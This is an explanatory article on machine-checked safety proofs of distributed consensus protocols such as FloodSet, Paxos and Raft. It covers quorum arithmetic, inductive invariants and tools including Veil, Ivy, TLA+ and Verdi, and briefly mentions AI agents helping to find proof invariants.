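# Machine-checked proofs of distributed protocols in Lean and Coq, and whether AI can write them

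## What does it mean to prove a distributed protocol correct?

A distributed protocol is a set of rules that several computers, called nodes, follow to do a job together by sending one another messages. Replicated databases and blockchains keep copies of the same data on many machines, and they rely on such protocols to keep the copies consistent while some machines are down, cut off from the others or under an attacker's control.

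Proving a protocol correct means showing mathematically that every possible run of it has the properties its designers want. In a machine-checked proof, a computer program verifies each step. Bondarev, Ziborov and Yanovich (2026), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, survey more than 20 protocols that researchers have verified with various tools. Sergey, in *Lean as a Multi-Modal Meta Verifier*, estimates that writing the proof for a large system by hand takes months to years, which is why there is interest in whether AI can write it instead.

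Testing is a poor substitute for proof because a distributed system's behavior depends on the order in which messages arrive and nodes act, and the number of possible orders is enormous. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, notes that a concurrent program can run correctly for years and then start failing often when a small change to the hardware or operating system produces new orderings. Informal proofs are risky too. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, gave a short, convincing argument for one of their theorems and then told readers to be suspicious of it. They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and knew of no area of mathematics or computer science where informal reasoning was more likely to go wrong.

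### Nodes, faults and consensus

The simplest way for a node to fail is to stop, which is called a crash fault. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) describes a protocol from the 1980s whose designers assumed that a machine either worked correctly or had stopped completely. A Byzantine node may do anything. It can acknowledge a request and throw the data away, or send one message to half of the nodes and a contradictory message to the rest, and the others may have no way to tell it from a working node. Nodes that follow the protocol are called honest. The Byzantine node gets its name from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which generals of a Byzantine army surround a city, communicate only by messenger, and must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

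The network is unreliable as well. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which introduced the protocol now known as PBFT, assumes a network that may lose, delay, duplicate or reorder messages. It also assumes an adversary that may coordinate all the faulty nodes but cannot forge an honest node's signature. In such a network, a node that has not answered may have crashed, or its answer may be on the way.

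Most of the protocols with machine-checked proofs solve some form of the consensus problem. Nodes start with proposed values and must settle on one. There are three requirements:

- Agreement: no two honest nodes decide different values.
- Validity: the decided value comes from the protocol's own execution, for example as some node's proposal, and is not an attacker's fabrication.
- Termination: every honest node eventually decides.

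A replicated database solves this problem once for each position in its log of operations. In a blockchain, agreement usually means that honest nodes never hold conflicting chains.

### Protocols as transition systems

A proof of agreement has to cover whole executions, because checking only the outputs after the protocol has finished can miss a decision. As NYU's course notes *Safety and Liveness* explain, a node may decide a value and then crash. Its decision is then missing from the final outputs, even though a client may already have acted on it.

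For this purpose a protocol is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a condition that defines the initial states, and a relation that defines which states can follow which. A state records the memory of every node and the messages in transit. Initially no node has failed and no messages are waiting. A step is typically the delivery of one message or a timer going off at one node, together with the node's response. An execution is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that starts in an initial state s₀ and moves from each state to the next by an allowed step. Usually many steps are possible at once and nothing determines which comes next, so one protocol has a vast number of executions.

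Leader election in a ring is a standard small example, and Sergey and Padon (2022) teach with it in *Verification of Distributed Protocols*. Each node has a unique number and can send messages only to the next node round the ring. The state records which numbers are waiting at which nodes, and which nodes have become leader. At the start, no numbers are waiting and there are no leaders. In each step, a node either sends its own number to the next node or takes a number that is waiting for it and compares it with its own. It passes on a higher number and drops a lower one. If the number is its own, it must have travelled the whole way round, and the node becomes leader. The ring can be any size, and the property to prove is that there is never more than one leader.

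Good choices in writing a protocol this way make the proof much easier. Lamport's model of Paxos, his widely used consensus protocol for crash faults, has a single variable holding the set of all messages ever sent. Messages are never removed from the set, so a lost message is one that no node acts on, and a duplicate is one that a node acts on twice. A crashed node is one that takes no further steps, so the model needs no separate representation of crashes either. For Byzantine faults, the usual model adds steps in which a faulty node can send any message that doesn't require forging a signature.

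The transition system is nearly always a simplified model. Bondarev and colleagues found that verification rarely covers a whole production implementation, and most efforts leave out the cryptography or assume it works.

### Safety and liveness

Agreement and validity require that something bad never happens, while termination requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this distinction precise. It treats every execution as infinite, repeating the last state forever if the program stops, and defines a property P as a set of executions. A protocol has the property if all of its executions belong to P.

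A set of executions P is a safety property if every execution outside P violates it at an identifiable point and nothing later can undo the violation. Formally, every execution σ outside P has a finite prefix α such that αβ is outside P for every continuation β. Agreement is a safety property because once two honest nodes have decided different values, no later event can undo that.

P is a liveness property if every finite execution α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P. Termination is a liveness property because, however long the nodes have run without deciding, they might still decide.

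A finite log can therefore show a safety violation but never a liveness violation. A cluster that has been stuck for an hour might still terminate. Lamport concedes that liveness is useless in theory, since a program that eventually finishes might take a billion years. He still thinks it is worth proving, because a program that never finishes won't finish soon enough, and because writing the proof requires understanding what has to happen before the program can finish.

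Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so these two classes cover everything one can require of single executions. Given a property P, let S contain every execution whose finite prefixes can all be extended to executions in P. S is a safety property. Let L contain everything in P and everything outside S. The only executions in both S and L are those in P, so S ∩ L = P. L is a liveness property because every finite execution can be extended to one in L. If a finite execution can be extended to an execution in P, that execution is also in L. If it can't, all its extensions are outside S and therefore in L.

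A correct protocol needs liveness as well as safety, because a protocol in which no node ever does anything still satisfies agreement. A safety proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds in every reachable state, whereas a liveness proof typically rests on a quantity that cannot decrease forever. The two proofs also need different assumptions. PBFT is safe however slow the network is, but Castro and Liskov guarantee progress only if message delays do not keep growing indefinitely, since no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in a fully asynchronous network.

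### Quorum arithmetic

Nearly every consensus protocol relies on counting votes for safety. A node decides a value after hearing from a quorum, a set of nodes large enough that any two such sets share an honest member. The required quorum size depends on the number of nodes n and the number of faults f that the protocol must tolerate.

With crash faults, a node cannot wait for more than n − f replies, because f nodes may be down. If n = 2f + 1, a quorum is therefore f + 1 nodes. Two quorums have 2f + 2 members in total, but there are only 2f + 1 nodes, so the quorums share at least one. One shared node is enough, because a node that can only crash never gives conflicting replies.

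With Byzantine faults the shared node might be the faulty one. Castro and Liskov reason as follows. A node must again be able to proceed after n − f replies. But the f silent nodes may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the replies came from Byzantine nodes. The honest replies must still outnumber the faulty ones, so n − 2f > f, and hence n > 3f. The smallest suitable number is n = 3f + 1, with quorums of n − f = 2f + 1. For two quorums A and B,

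|A ∩ B| ≥ |A| + |B| − n = 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1.

At most f of these shared nodes are Byzantine, so at least one is honest.

For f = 1, there are four nodes, and any three form a quorum. The quorums {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} share nodes 1 and 2. Suppose that node 2 is Byzantine, that honest nodes vote only once, and that nodes 1, 2 and 3 have voted for value A. Value B can still get a vote from node 4 and a second, contradictory vote from node 2. The third vote would have to come from node 1 or node 3, but both are honest and have already voted for A, so no honest node can decide B.

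The scheme fails with three nodes. Because one node may be silent, a quorum can only have two nodes, and the quorums {1, 2} and {2, 3} share only node 2. If node 2 votes for A in its messages to node 1 and for B in its messages to node 3, node 1 can decide A and node 3 can decide B.

Lamport and colleagues proved the corresponding bound for their generals, showing that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. This bound applies to unsigned messages. With unforgeable signatures, the generals can cope with any number of traitors. PBFT's nodes also sign their messages, but PBFT still needs 3f + 1 nodes because the 1982 paper assumes that every message arrives and that a general can detect a missing one, and an asynchronous network guarantees neither.

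### Proof assistants, solvers and model checkers

A proof assistant is a program with a formal language for writing definitions and for stating and proving theorems about them. The two that matter most here are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). Rocq's developers completed the renaming with version 9.0 on 12 March 2025 (Rocq Prover, *Rocq 9.0.0*, 2025), so older papers call it Coq.

To verify a protocol in either system, the user defines its states and steps, then writes agreement as a theorem. The theorem is roughly that for every f, every set of 3f + 1 nodes of which at most f are Byzantine, and every reachable state, any two honest nodes that have decided chose the same value. The user then writes the proof, mostly by calling tactics, which are small programs that carry out reasoning such as a case split or arithmetic. The tactics must produce a complete formal proof, which the kernel checks.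 The kernel is a small program that implements the rules of the logic and little else. A buggy tactic or a wrong guess, by a human or an AI, can waste time, but a correct kernel will not accept a false theorem. Users can also export a Lean proof and check it with a separate program.

The number of nodes in such a theorem is a variable, so one proof covers networks of every size. Proof assistants can also express almost any property a mathematician can, but writing the proofs takes manual labour.

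Ivy, Dafny and Verus automate much of that labour. The user writes the protocol or program and the properties that its steps must preserve. The tool translates the claim into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides many such formulas automatically, so the user may not have to write any proof. But the user has to trust the translation and the solver, which are much larger programs than a kernel. And since no algorithm can decide every formula, solvers rely on heuristics and sometimes run out of time. Padon quotes the developers of one verified system, Komodo, who complained that a small edit could cause timeouts in seemingly unrelated proofs.

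Ivy addresses this by restricting the user to a logic in which the question is always decidable and a failed check yields a concrete, finite counterexample. Protocols need some rephrasing to fit this logic. For instance, a quorum is represented as an abstract object instead of a set of 2f + 1 nodes, with an axiom that any two quorums share a suitable node. The arithmetic that justifies the axiom is done separately.

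Some newer tools combine the approaches. Veil is a protocol verifier inside Lean that calls SMT solvers, and Lean's kernel can then check the proofs the solvers return, according to the Lean website's *Veil* page.

TLA+, Lamport's specification language, describes a protocol as a formula made of an initial condition and a next-step relation. To prove a property of the protocol, the user breaks the proof into a hierarchy of steps, and the TLA+ proof system, TLAPS, sends the lowest-level steps to automatic provers. Lamport admits that these steps must sometimes be "infuriatingly simple", and that machine-checked proofs take more time than engineers generally have. Engineers therefore mostly use TLA+ with a model checker.

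A model checker explores every reachable state of one small instance of a protocol. It needs no proof, and it prints the execution that leads to any violation it finds, so it is very good at catching bugs. But even a small instance can have too many states to explore. Bondarev and colleagues report that TLC, one of two model checkers for TLA+, explored 206 million states to check the consensus algorithm of the Ceph storage system with four nodes and two proposed values. TLC failed on TetraBFT, a Byzantine protocol, with four nodes, three values and five rounds.

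Even a completed check proves the protocol correct only for the instance checked. Suppose each node votes once and a value wins with half of the votes, rounded up. With three nodes, a value needs two votes to win, so two values would need four, and agreement holds. It also holds for five and seven nodes, so a model checker would pass all three cases. With four nodes, two can vote for A and two for B, and both values win. An attempt to prove agreement with n as a variable would expose this problem immediately, because the proof needs the sizes of two quorums to add up to more than n, and for even n they add up to exactly n.

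Some techniques extend model checking to every network size. Tholoniat and Gramoli verified the Red Belly blockchain's consensus for all n ≥ 3f + 1 with the tool ByMC, which counts how many nodes are at each point of the protocol instead of tracking them one by one. The method suits protocols in which all nodes follow the same rules, round by round, and wait for fixed thresholds of messages. It works poorly when the membership changes as the protocol runs.

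## How is a safety proof built?

Nearly every safety proof uses an inductive invariant, a property that is true at the start, remains true after every step and implies safety. Checking a proposed invariant is largely mechanical, and most of the work goes into finding one.

FloodSet, a small consensus protocol, is a good example. In his tutorial *Verifying Distributed Protocols in Veil* (February 2026), Sergey takes it from description to finished proof using Veil, the Lean-based verifier he develops with colleagues at the National University of Singapore.

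### FloodSet and its model

FloodSet lets nodes agree on a value even if up to t of them crash. The protocol is synchronous, which means that the nodes work in numbered rounds and every message arrives before the next round starts. Each node starts with its own value. In each of t + 1 rounds, it sends every value it knows to all the nodes, and after the last round it decides on the smallest value it knows.

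The difficulty is that a node may crash during a broadcast, after reaching only some nodes. Sergey's *Multi-Modal Verification of Distributed Systems in Lean* gives an example with three nodes and t = 1. A and B start with 1, and C starts with 0. C crashes in round 1 after its value has reached A but not B, so A has {0, 1} and B has only {1}. If they decided after round 1, A would choose 0 and B would choose 1. In round 2, A sends the 0 to B, and both decide 0.

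In general, if t nodes crash over t + 1 rounds, at least one round has no crash. In that round, every live node receives the same values. Later crashes don't change this, because the crashing node has no value that the others lack.

The Veil model describes all the nodes at once. Its state consists of:

- t, the maximum number of crashes, which never changes
- round and crashCount, two counters that start at 0
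- initialValue(n), the value that node n starts with, which can be anything
- seen(n, v), true if node n knows the value v
- decision(n, v), true if node n has decided v
- alive(n), and crashedInThisRound(n), which marks nodes that crashed since the current round began

Three actions change this state:

- crash(n) can happen if rounds remain, fewer than t nodes have crashed and n is alive. It marks n as dead and as crashed in this round, and adds 1 to crashCount.
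- advanceRound can happen while round < t + 1. Every live node learns all the values that any live node has seen. Veil also picks an arbitrary table of which newly crashed nodes still reached which live ones, and adds those values too. The action then clears the crashedInThisRound marks and adds 1 to round.
- nodeDecide(n) can happen once round = t + 1, if n is alive. Node n decides the smallest value it has seen.

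The model contains no messages. In a synchronous network, a message arrives within its round or not at all, so `advanceRound` can update what every participant knows in one step.

Agreement is then the formula

∀ n₁, n₂, v₁, v₂. decision(n₁, v₁) ∧ decision(n₂, v₂) → v₁ = v₂.

Since n₁ and n₂ may be the same node, this also rules out one node deciding two values, which the model's state would otherwise permit. Validity requires that every decided value is some node's initial value.

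### Testing before proving

It makes sense to look for bugs before attempting a proof. Sergey ran Veil's model checker with three nodes, two values and t = 1. It explored 54,904 states, 362 of them distinct, and found no violation. Nearly all the repetition comes from partial delivery. With three nodes, the table of who still hears from whom has nine yes-or-no entries, so there are 512 possible tables. The checker tries every table in each of the 106 states from which a round can end, which accounts for 512 × 106 = 54,272 of the states explored.

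Sergey then planted a bug by deleting the requirement that a node decide its smallest value. The checker printed an execution in which node 0 decides 0 and node 1 decides 1. He also deleted the line that records decisions. This time the checker found nothing wrong, because nodes that never decide can't disagree. To catch this kind of mistake, he added the property that no node ever decides, which he wanted to fail. In the working model it does fail, because the checker finds an execution in which a node decides.

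None of this covers four nodes, or two crashes. For that, Veil needs a proof.

### Why agreement cannot prove itself

Write Init(s) if s is an initial state, Tr(s, s′) if one step leads from s to s′, and Safety(s) if s satisfies the properties to prove. A property Inv is an inductive invariant that proves safety if it meets three conditions:

- Initiation: ∀ s. Init(s) → Inv(s)
- Consecution: ∀ s, s′. Inv(s) ∧ Tr(s, s′) → Inv(s′)
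- Safety: ∀ s. Inv(s) → Safety(s)

The first two conditions show, by induction on the length of the execution, that Inv holds in every reachable state. The third then gives safety. Each condition concerns at most one step, so all three can be proved without reasoning about whole executions. Inv can also hold in many unreachable states, as long as those states are safe and no step from them leads to a state where Inv is false.

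The obvious first candidate for Inv is agreement and validity together. Veil generated 12 theorems for this candidate, proved 10 and refuted two. Both refuted theorems concern nodeDecide, because no other action changes a decision.

In the counterexample for agreement, node 1 has already decided 1, but the only entry in the seen relation is that node 0 has seen 0. No two decisions conflict yet, so agreement holds. Node 0 then decides 0, the smallest value it has seen, and agreement fails.

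FloodSet can't reach this state, because a node never decides a value it hasn't seen. But consecution must hold for every state that satisfies Inv, reachable or not, and Inv doesn't yet exclude this one. Such a state is called a counterexample to induction. It shows that Inv is too weak, not that the protocol is wrong.

The remedy is to add the missing fact to Inv:

∀ n, v. decision(n, v) → seen(n, v).

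With this addition, Veil finds another counterexample. Nodes 0 and 1 carry the mark for having crashed in this round, yet both are alive and crashCount is 0. Sergey excludes this with a second invariant:

∀ n. crashedInThisRound(n) → ¬alive(n).

Veil then finds another counterexample, and the process repeats until every theorem is proved. No algorithm can always find a suitable invariant, even when the property is true. Claude Code, a coding agent, found most of the invariants for FloodSet within a couple of minutes.

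The two additions above are bookkeeping. FloodSet works because some round has no crash, and at some point the invariant has to capture that argument as a fact about a single state. One formulation that does so is:

*Either all nodes that are alive or crashed in this round have seen the same values, or crashCount ≥ round + c,* where c is 1 if some node has crashed in this round and 0 otherwise.

At the start the second alternative holds, because both counters and c are 0. The three actions preserve the invariant for the following reasons:

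- crash moves a node from "alive" to "crashed in this round", so the first alternative is unaffected. If the second one held, it still does, since crashCount goes up by 1 and c goes up by at most 1.
- advanceRound leaves all live nodes with the same values if they and the newly crashed nodes already agreed, or if nobody crashed in this round. Otherwise c was 1 and crashCount ≥ round + 1. Afterwards round is 1 higher and c is 0, so the second alternative still holds.
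- nodeDecide changes nothing that the invariant mentions.

When round reaches t + 1, the second alternative would require at least t + 1 crashes, but crash cannot raise crashCount above t. So all live nodes have seen the same values and therefore share the same smallest value. The full inductive invariant also needs three simpler facts: crashCount ≤ t; every value a node has seen is some node's initial value; and if a node has decided, then round is t + 1, the node is alive and its decision is the smallest value it has seen.

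### From actions to formulas

Veil's users write actions much like a program, but a solver needs formulas. *Veil*, the 2025 paper that introduced the tool (Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues), explains the translation, which uses weakest preconditions. For an action a and a property Q, wp(a, Q) is the weakest condition on the state before a that guarantees Q afterwards, whatever arbitrary choices a makes. Consecution then becomes one formula per action, Inv → wp(a, Inv), called a verification condition. A few rules are enough to compute wp:

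- For "require P", it is P → Q, since the action can't happen unless P holds.
- For an assignment x := e, it is Q with e in place of x.
- For an arbitrary choice of x, it is ∀ x. Q.
- For a followed by b, it is wp(a, wp(b, Q)).

Take the action crash(n) and the invariant that nodes crashed in this round are not alive. After the action, a node m has the crash mark if it had the mark before or if m = n, and it is alive if it was alive before and m ≠ n. The weakest precondition is therefore

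round < t + 1 ∧ crashCount < t ∧ alive(n) → ∀ m. (crashedInThisRound(m) ∨ m = n) → ¬(alive(m) ∧ m ≠ n).

If m = n, the last part is immediately true. If m ≠ n, it follows from the invariant in the old state. A solver does this kind of reasoning in a fraction of a second.

Weakest preconditions avoid using "there exists" over relations, which SMT solvers can't handle. A more obvious translation would describe each command as a relation between the state before and the state after, then chain these relations together. Chaining them requires stating that an intermediate state exists, and a state contains whole relations such as `seen`. Veil also generates a Lean proof for each action that its weakest precondition matches its step relation, provided that none of the action's assertions fail.

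To prove a verification condition, Veil uses an SMT solver to check whether the condition's negation can be true. If it can't, the condition is proved. If it can, the solver returns a state that makes the negation true, which is the counterexample to induction. Veil then shrinks the counterexample by reducing first the number of nodes and values, then the number of entries in each relation. The developers found this crucial for making counterexamples understandable. If the solver stops without an answer or runs out of time (the default limit is five seconds per query), Veil tries a second solver.

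If both solvers fail, the user can prove the condition by hand with ordinary Lean tactics, starting from the theorem statement that Veil prints. The 2025 paper gives an example from the Suzuki–Kasami algorithm, which lets only one node at a time enter a critical section. The proof that the action "enter" preserves this property takes about ten lines and uses two of the invariants: a node in the critical section holds the privilege to be there, and only one node holds the privilege. Partway through such a proof, the user can call the solver again on whatever remains. Often a case split or a simplification is enough for the solver to finish, and if the remaining goal is false, the user gets a counterexample.

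By default, the 2025 version of Veil accepted a solver's result without having Lean check the proof. Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from Building an Auto-Active Verifier in Lean* that adding this check makes verification take three to five times as long.

### Fitting a protocol into decidable logic

SMT solvers are least predictable on formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists". Taube, Losa and colleagues called this unpredictability a major hurdle to using automated provers. To avoid it, they split a proof into modules so that every verification condition falls within a logic that a solver can always decide.

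The usual choice, and the one behind Ivy, is effectively propositional logic, or EPR, a decidable fragment of first-order logic. First-order logic allows "for all" and "there exists" over individual things such as nodes and values, but not over sets or relations. In EPR's basic form, a formula may contain relations and constants but no functions, and every "there exists" comes before every "for all":

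∃ x₁, …, xₘ ∀ y₁, …, yₖ. φ

If such a formula is true in some structure, even an infinite one, it stays true when we remove every element except those that the constants and x₁, …, xₘ stand for. The "for all" part was true of every element, so it is still true of those that remain. Any such formula that can be true is therefore true in a structure with at most m elements plus one for each constant. The solver only has to search structures up to that size, which is why Ivy's counterexamples are always finite.

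Ivy's users propose an invariant and strengthen it after each counterexample, as Sergey did with FloodSet. Sergey estimates that a proof takes two to five days in a decidable logic, weeks in an undecidable logic with SMT solvers, and months or more in an interactive proof assistant.

The price is that protocols rarely fit EPR as their designers wrote them. Leader election in a ring compares numbers and passes messages from neighbour to neighbour. EPR has no arithmetic, so the model replaces numbers with abstract elements and a relation ≤, together with axioms which make it a total order. The comparison is all the protocol needs. First-order logic also can't express "reachable by repeatedly moving to the next node", so the model uses a relation btw(a, b, c), meaning that b lies between a and c on the way round. The crucial invariant is then easy to write. If the number of node s is waiting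 at node d, every node between them has a lower number:

∀ s, n, d. pending(s, d) ∧ btw(s, n, d) → n ≤ s.

Quorums are harder to handle because the axiom that any two quorums share a node has the form "for all quorums there exists a node", which breaks the basic rule about quantifier order. A less restrictive version of EPR distinguishes types of element and allows this axiom, provided that no statement has the form "for all nodes there exists a quorum". But a natural invariant for a voting protocol is that for every node that has decided, there exists a quorum that voted for its value. Each node may then require a new quorum, and each pair of quorums may require a new node, so the argument that a small structure is enough no longer works.

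*Paxos Made EPR* (2017) shows how to remove such cycles. The user first models the protocol in unrestricted first-order logic, then transforms the model step by step until checking it and its invariant is decidable. The method worked for Paxos and five variants, and produced the first formal proofs of three of the variants: Vertical Paxos, Fast Paxos and Stoppable Paxos. But the transformations take skill. Veil's developers complain of "contorted specifications" that only experts in decidable reasoning can design.

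Veil encourages but doesn't require users to stay within a decidable fragment. The FloodSet model is outside EPR because it uses natural numbers to count rounds and crashes. The solver still proved every condition, which Sergey attributes partly to luck with the encoding.

### How Veil compares with Ivy

In the 2025 paper, Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues ran Veil and Ivy on a laptop on 16 protocol models, with 85 actions and 185 invariants in total. Veil verified all 16 without any manual proof, 14 of them in under 15 seconds. Ivy, with a limit of 300 seconds, failed on two.

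Four of the models were outside EPR. For these, the team switched off Ivy's check that a model belongs to the decidable fragment. The table compares them with a version of Paxos that fits EPR.

| Model | In EPR? | Veil | Ivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxos, rewritten for EPR | yes | 3.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Paxos, first-order version | no | 4.8 s | timed out |
| Vertical Paxos, first-order version | no | 19.0 s | timed out |
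| Suzuki–Kasami with integers | no | 6.5 s | 0.2 s |
| Reliable Broadcast | no | 8.5 s | 1.5 s |

Paxos therefore needs the rewriting in Ivy but not in Veil. This saves experts real effort, though the evidence comes from only four models. Solver performance also remains unpredictable outside the fragment. To verify Suzuki–Kasami in 6.5 seconds, the team had to turn off one of the solver's default options. With the option on, the same proof took about 120 seconds.

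When Ivy succeeds, it is usually much faster than Veil. Pîrlea and colleagues say that Veil is more than ten times slower, mainly because it justifies each step of its translation with a proven theorem, while Ivy only prints the formula for the solver. The difference matters most on easy problems. On the hardest model, a randomized consensus protocol called Rabia, the solver takes most of the time, and Veil took 157 seconds while Ivy took 49.

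These experiments also say nothing about the effort of finding invariants, because every model came with its invariants already written.

The Lean fallback was useful for two protocols whose earlier proofs had each needed two tools. The Stellar consensus protocol's definition refers to arbitrary sets of nodes, which first-order logic can't express. Its original verifiers replaced these sets with axioms in Ivy and justified the axioms separately in another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL. In Veil, both parts are in Lean, so nobody has to copy the axioms by hand from one tool to the other. For Rabia, some invariants need induction on the number of phases, which is also beyond first-order logic. The Veil team proved these interactively in Lean, using the invariants that the solver had already checked, and in doing so found a mismatch between the earlier Ivy and Rocq versions.

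### Scenarios instead of one global invariant

All of these proofs still need someone to find an invariant that rules out states that never occur. *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols* (Ang, Pîrlea and Mathur, 2026) argues that invariants are the wrong way to think about a protocol, because designers explain their protocols by walking through typical executions, and an inductive invariant omits that context.

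Their example is again the ring election. Suppose the invariant so far is that any leader, and any node that receives its own number, has the highest number. The counterexample is a state where a lower-numbered node is about to receive its own number. Excluding just that state doesn't help, because the solver then finds a counterexample one step earlier, where the number is waiting at the previous node. The more general invariant about all the nodes that a number has passed does work, but nothing in the counterexample indicates it.

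A scenario is a formal description of representative executions, written rather like a regular expression. For the ring, the scenario lets one node's number travel as far as it can, then the next node's number, and so on. Real executions interleave these journeys, but steps that handle different numbers don't affect each other, so their order can be swapped without changing the final state. The proof has three parts:

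- Swapping is sound: whenever the scenario treats two steps as swappable, doing them in the other order is also possible and leads to the same state.
- Coverage: swaps can turn every possible execution into one that the scenario describes.
- Correctness: the executions that the scenario describes are safe.

The first two parts don't mention the safety property, so they can be reused to prove other properties of the same protocol.

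Scenario proofs still need invariants, since the user has to supply one for each loop in a scenario. These are typically easier to find, because the loop runs in a fixed order like an ordinary program, and the invariant doesn't have to hold under every possible interleaving. For the ring, the outer loop only needs the invariant that no node except the highest-numbered one ever becomes leader.

Some of the difficulty moves to choosing the representative order, which Ang and colleagues say may be the hardest and most creative part. They have scenario proofs for six protocols, including two-phase commit and single-decree Paxos, which decides one value. For Paxos, running the journeys one after another isn't enough, so the user has to find a cleverer order.

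## Which consensus protocols have been proved safe, and at what cost?

Most of the best-known consensus protocols, including Paxos, Raft and PBFT, have machine-checked safety proofs. Many cover only a simplified model, as the FloodSet proof does. Proofs about code that runs on real machines are rarer and usually much longer. The best-known one, for Raft, has about 50,000 lines of proof for 530 lines of code.

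### Verdi: carrying a proof to a worse network

It is hard to prove at once that a distributed program does its job and that it copes with lost messages, duplicates and crashes. Verdi, a Rocq framework that a University of Washington team published in 2015, separates the two proofs. The programmer writes a system that assumes an idealized network and proves it correct under that assumption. A system transformer then rewrites the system to tolerate more faults, with a proof that the original guarantees still hold.

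Wilcox, Woos and colleagues demonstrate this in *Verdi* with a lock service. A server lends a single lock to client machines, called agents. It keeps a queue of agents, and the agent at the head holds the lock. When that agent sends an Unlock message, the server removes the agent from the queue and sends a Grant message to the next one. In the initial network model, messages can arrive in any order, but each arrives exactly once and no machine crashes.

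The safety property is that two agents never hold the lock at the same time. The inductive invariant has four parts:

- An agent that holds the lock is at the head of the queue.
- If a Grant message is in transit, its recipient is at the head of the queue and doesn't hold the lock yet.
- If an Unlock message is in transit, its sender is at the head of the queue and no longer holds the lock.
- At most one Grant or Unlock message is in transit.

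The proof takes about 500 lines of Rocq, but it no longer applies if the network can duplicate messages. Suppose agent A releases the lock and the network copies its Unlock message. The server handles one copy, A requests the lock again and gets it, and agent B joins the queue. Then the second copy arrives. The server treats it as a new release and grants the lock to B while A still holds it.

The usual remedy is to number the messages. Each node remembers which numbers it has seen from each sender and ignores repeats. A programmer who added this by hand would need a new invariant and a new proof. Verdi's sequence-numbering transformer, SeqNum, adds it to any system S, with a general theorem:

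*If a property Φ holds for every trace of S on a network without duplication, then Φ holds for every trace of SeqNum(S) on a network with duplication.*

A trace is the sequence of inputs and outputs visible to the system's users. To prove the theorem, Wilcox and colleagues match each execution of SeqNum(S) with an execution of S. They take a state of SeqNum(S), strip out the sequence numbers and delete every message that its recipient would ignore, which leaves a state of S. They then check each kind of step:

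- If the network duplicates a message, the stripped state stays the same, so S does nothing.
- If a node receives a repeat, it ignores it, and again S does nothing.
- If a node receives a message for the first time, S takes the same delivery step.
- If a user gives a node some input, S handles the same input.

By induction, every trace of SeqNum(S) is also a trace of S, and Φ is already known to hold for all traces of S. The proof is 576 lines long, and every Verdi system can reuse it.

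Raft is also a transformer. It turns a single-machine program into a replicated one that tolerates crashes and reboots as well as lost, reordered and duplicated messages. The team verified a simple single-machine key-value store in about 300 lines and applied the Raft transformer to it. Rocq translated the result into OCaml code, which handled 34 requests per second in a small test on three machines, compared with 39 for etcd, a widely used store that also runs Raft.

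Users still have to trust several things that the proof doesn't cover, including the specification, the network model, Rocq's kernel and its translator to OCaml, the OCaml compiler, and a small program that connects the verified code to the real network. *Trillium* (2021) also notes that the transformer approach makes it difficult for client programs to build on a verified system, and that Verdi's language has no concurrency within a node.

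### Why Raft needed 90 invariants

Raft keeps identical logs of commands on several nodes. It divides time into numbered terms, and in each term the nodes try to elect a leader by majority vote. The leader adds new commands to its log and sends them to the other nodes. Once a majority has stored a command, it is committed and the nodes can execute it. The main property to prove is state machine safety, which means all nodes execute the same commands in the same order.

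Wilcox and colleagues first proved that state machine safety implies linearizability, which guarantees to clients that the cluster behaves as if a single machine handled requests one at a time. This proof took about 5,000 lines and left several facts about Raft unproved. Woos, Wilcox and colleagues completed it in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, adding about 45,000 lines. The complete proof uses 90 invariants.

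One reason for the large number is that the code forgets things the proof needs. Take the property that each term has at most one leader. The informal argument is short: a leader needs votes from a majority, any two majorities share a node, and a node votes only once per term. But a Raft node stores only its vote for the current term, so the argument can't refer to earlier votes. The team therefore added ghost variables, which record history for the proof and don't exist in the running code. One lists every vote a node has ever cast, and another lists the supporters each node had in each term. The short argument then becomes three invariants:

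- The leader of a term has a majority of the nodes on its list of supporters.
- Every supporter on the list has a recorded vote for that leader in that term.
- No node has recorded votes for two candidates in the same term.

Two leaders in one term would share a supporter, which would have voted for both, so they must be the same node.

Another reason is that the parts of Raft depend on one another. A new leader must have every committed command in its log, or it could overwrite some of them. Raft ensures this during elections, because nodes do not vote for a candidate whose log is behind their own. An invariant about logs therefore relies on invariants about elections, and strengthening one often means changing the others. There are also many routine facts to prove. For example, every copy of a log, including those in ghost variables, must have its entries in order, with no two at the same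 position.

Woos and colleagues began with a proof on paper, but it left out details that mattered. Whenever they got stuck, they added or strengthened an invariant, then repaired every proof the change broke. At first these repairs took most of their time. They spent roughly 18 months developing techniques to reduce them, such as a lemma that automatically extends facts about a node's log to the copies in ghost variables.

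The techniques later helped when the team swapped two function calls so that leaders would answer clients sooner. The team repaired all 85 invariants about Raft's internal state in about three hours, and the other five, which describe behavior visible to clients, in about three more. Woos and colleagues admit that this change suited their techniques unusually well.

While working on the proof, the team also found a serious bug in its own code that ordinary testing would probably have missed. After a complicated sequence of failures, servers could delete committed commands.

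Verdi's Raft does not support reconfiguration (adding or removing servers) or deleting old log entries to save space, though both are important in practice. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) uses TLAPS to prove safety for a model of the MongoDB database's Raft-based reconfiguration protocol, but not for MongoDB's code. Verdi has since become a test bed for AI proof writing, for instance in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025).

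### IronFleet and Grove: more realistic systems

Microsoft Research's IronFleet, also from 2015, includes a Paxos library with practical features that Verdi's Raft lacks, such as deleting old log entries. Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, in *IronFleet*, wrote it in Dafny, so an SMT solver filled in many of the proof steps. They describe the system in three layers:

- The specification says that the replicated application must give the same outputs as one running on a single machine. It is 85 lines long.
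- The protocol layer describes nodes that run Paxos, with idealized data such as integers of unlimited size.
- The implementation is efficient code that handles real network packets.

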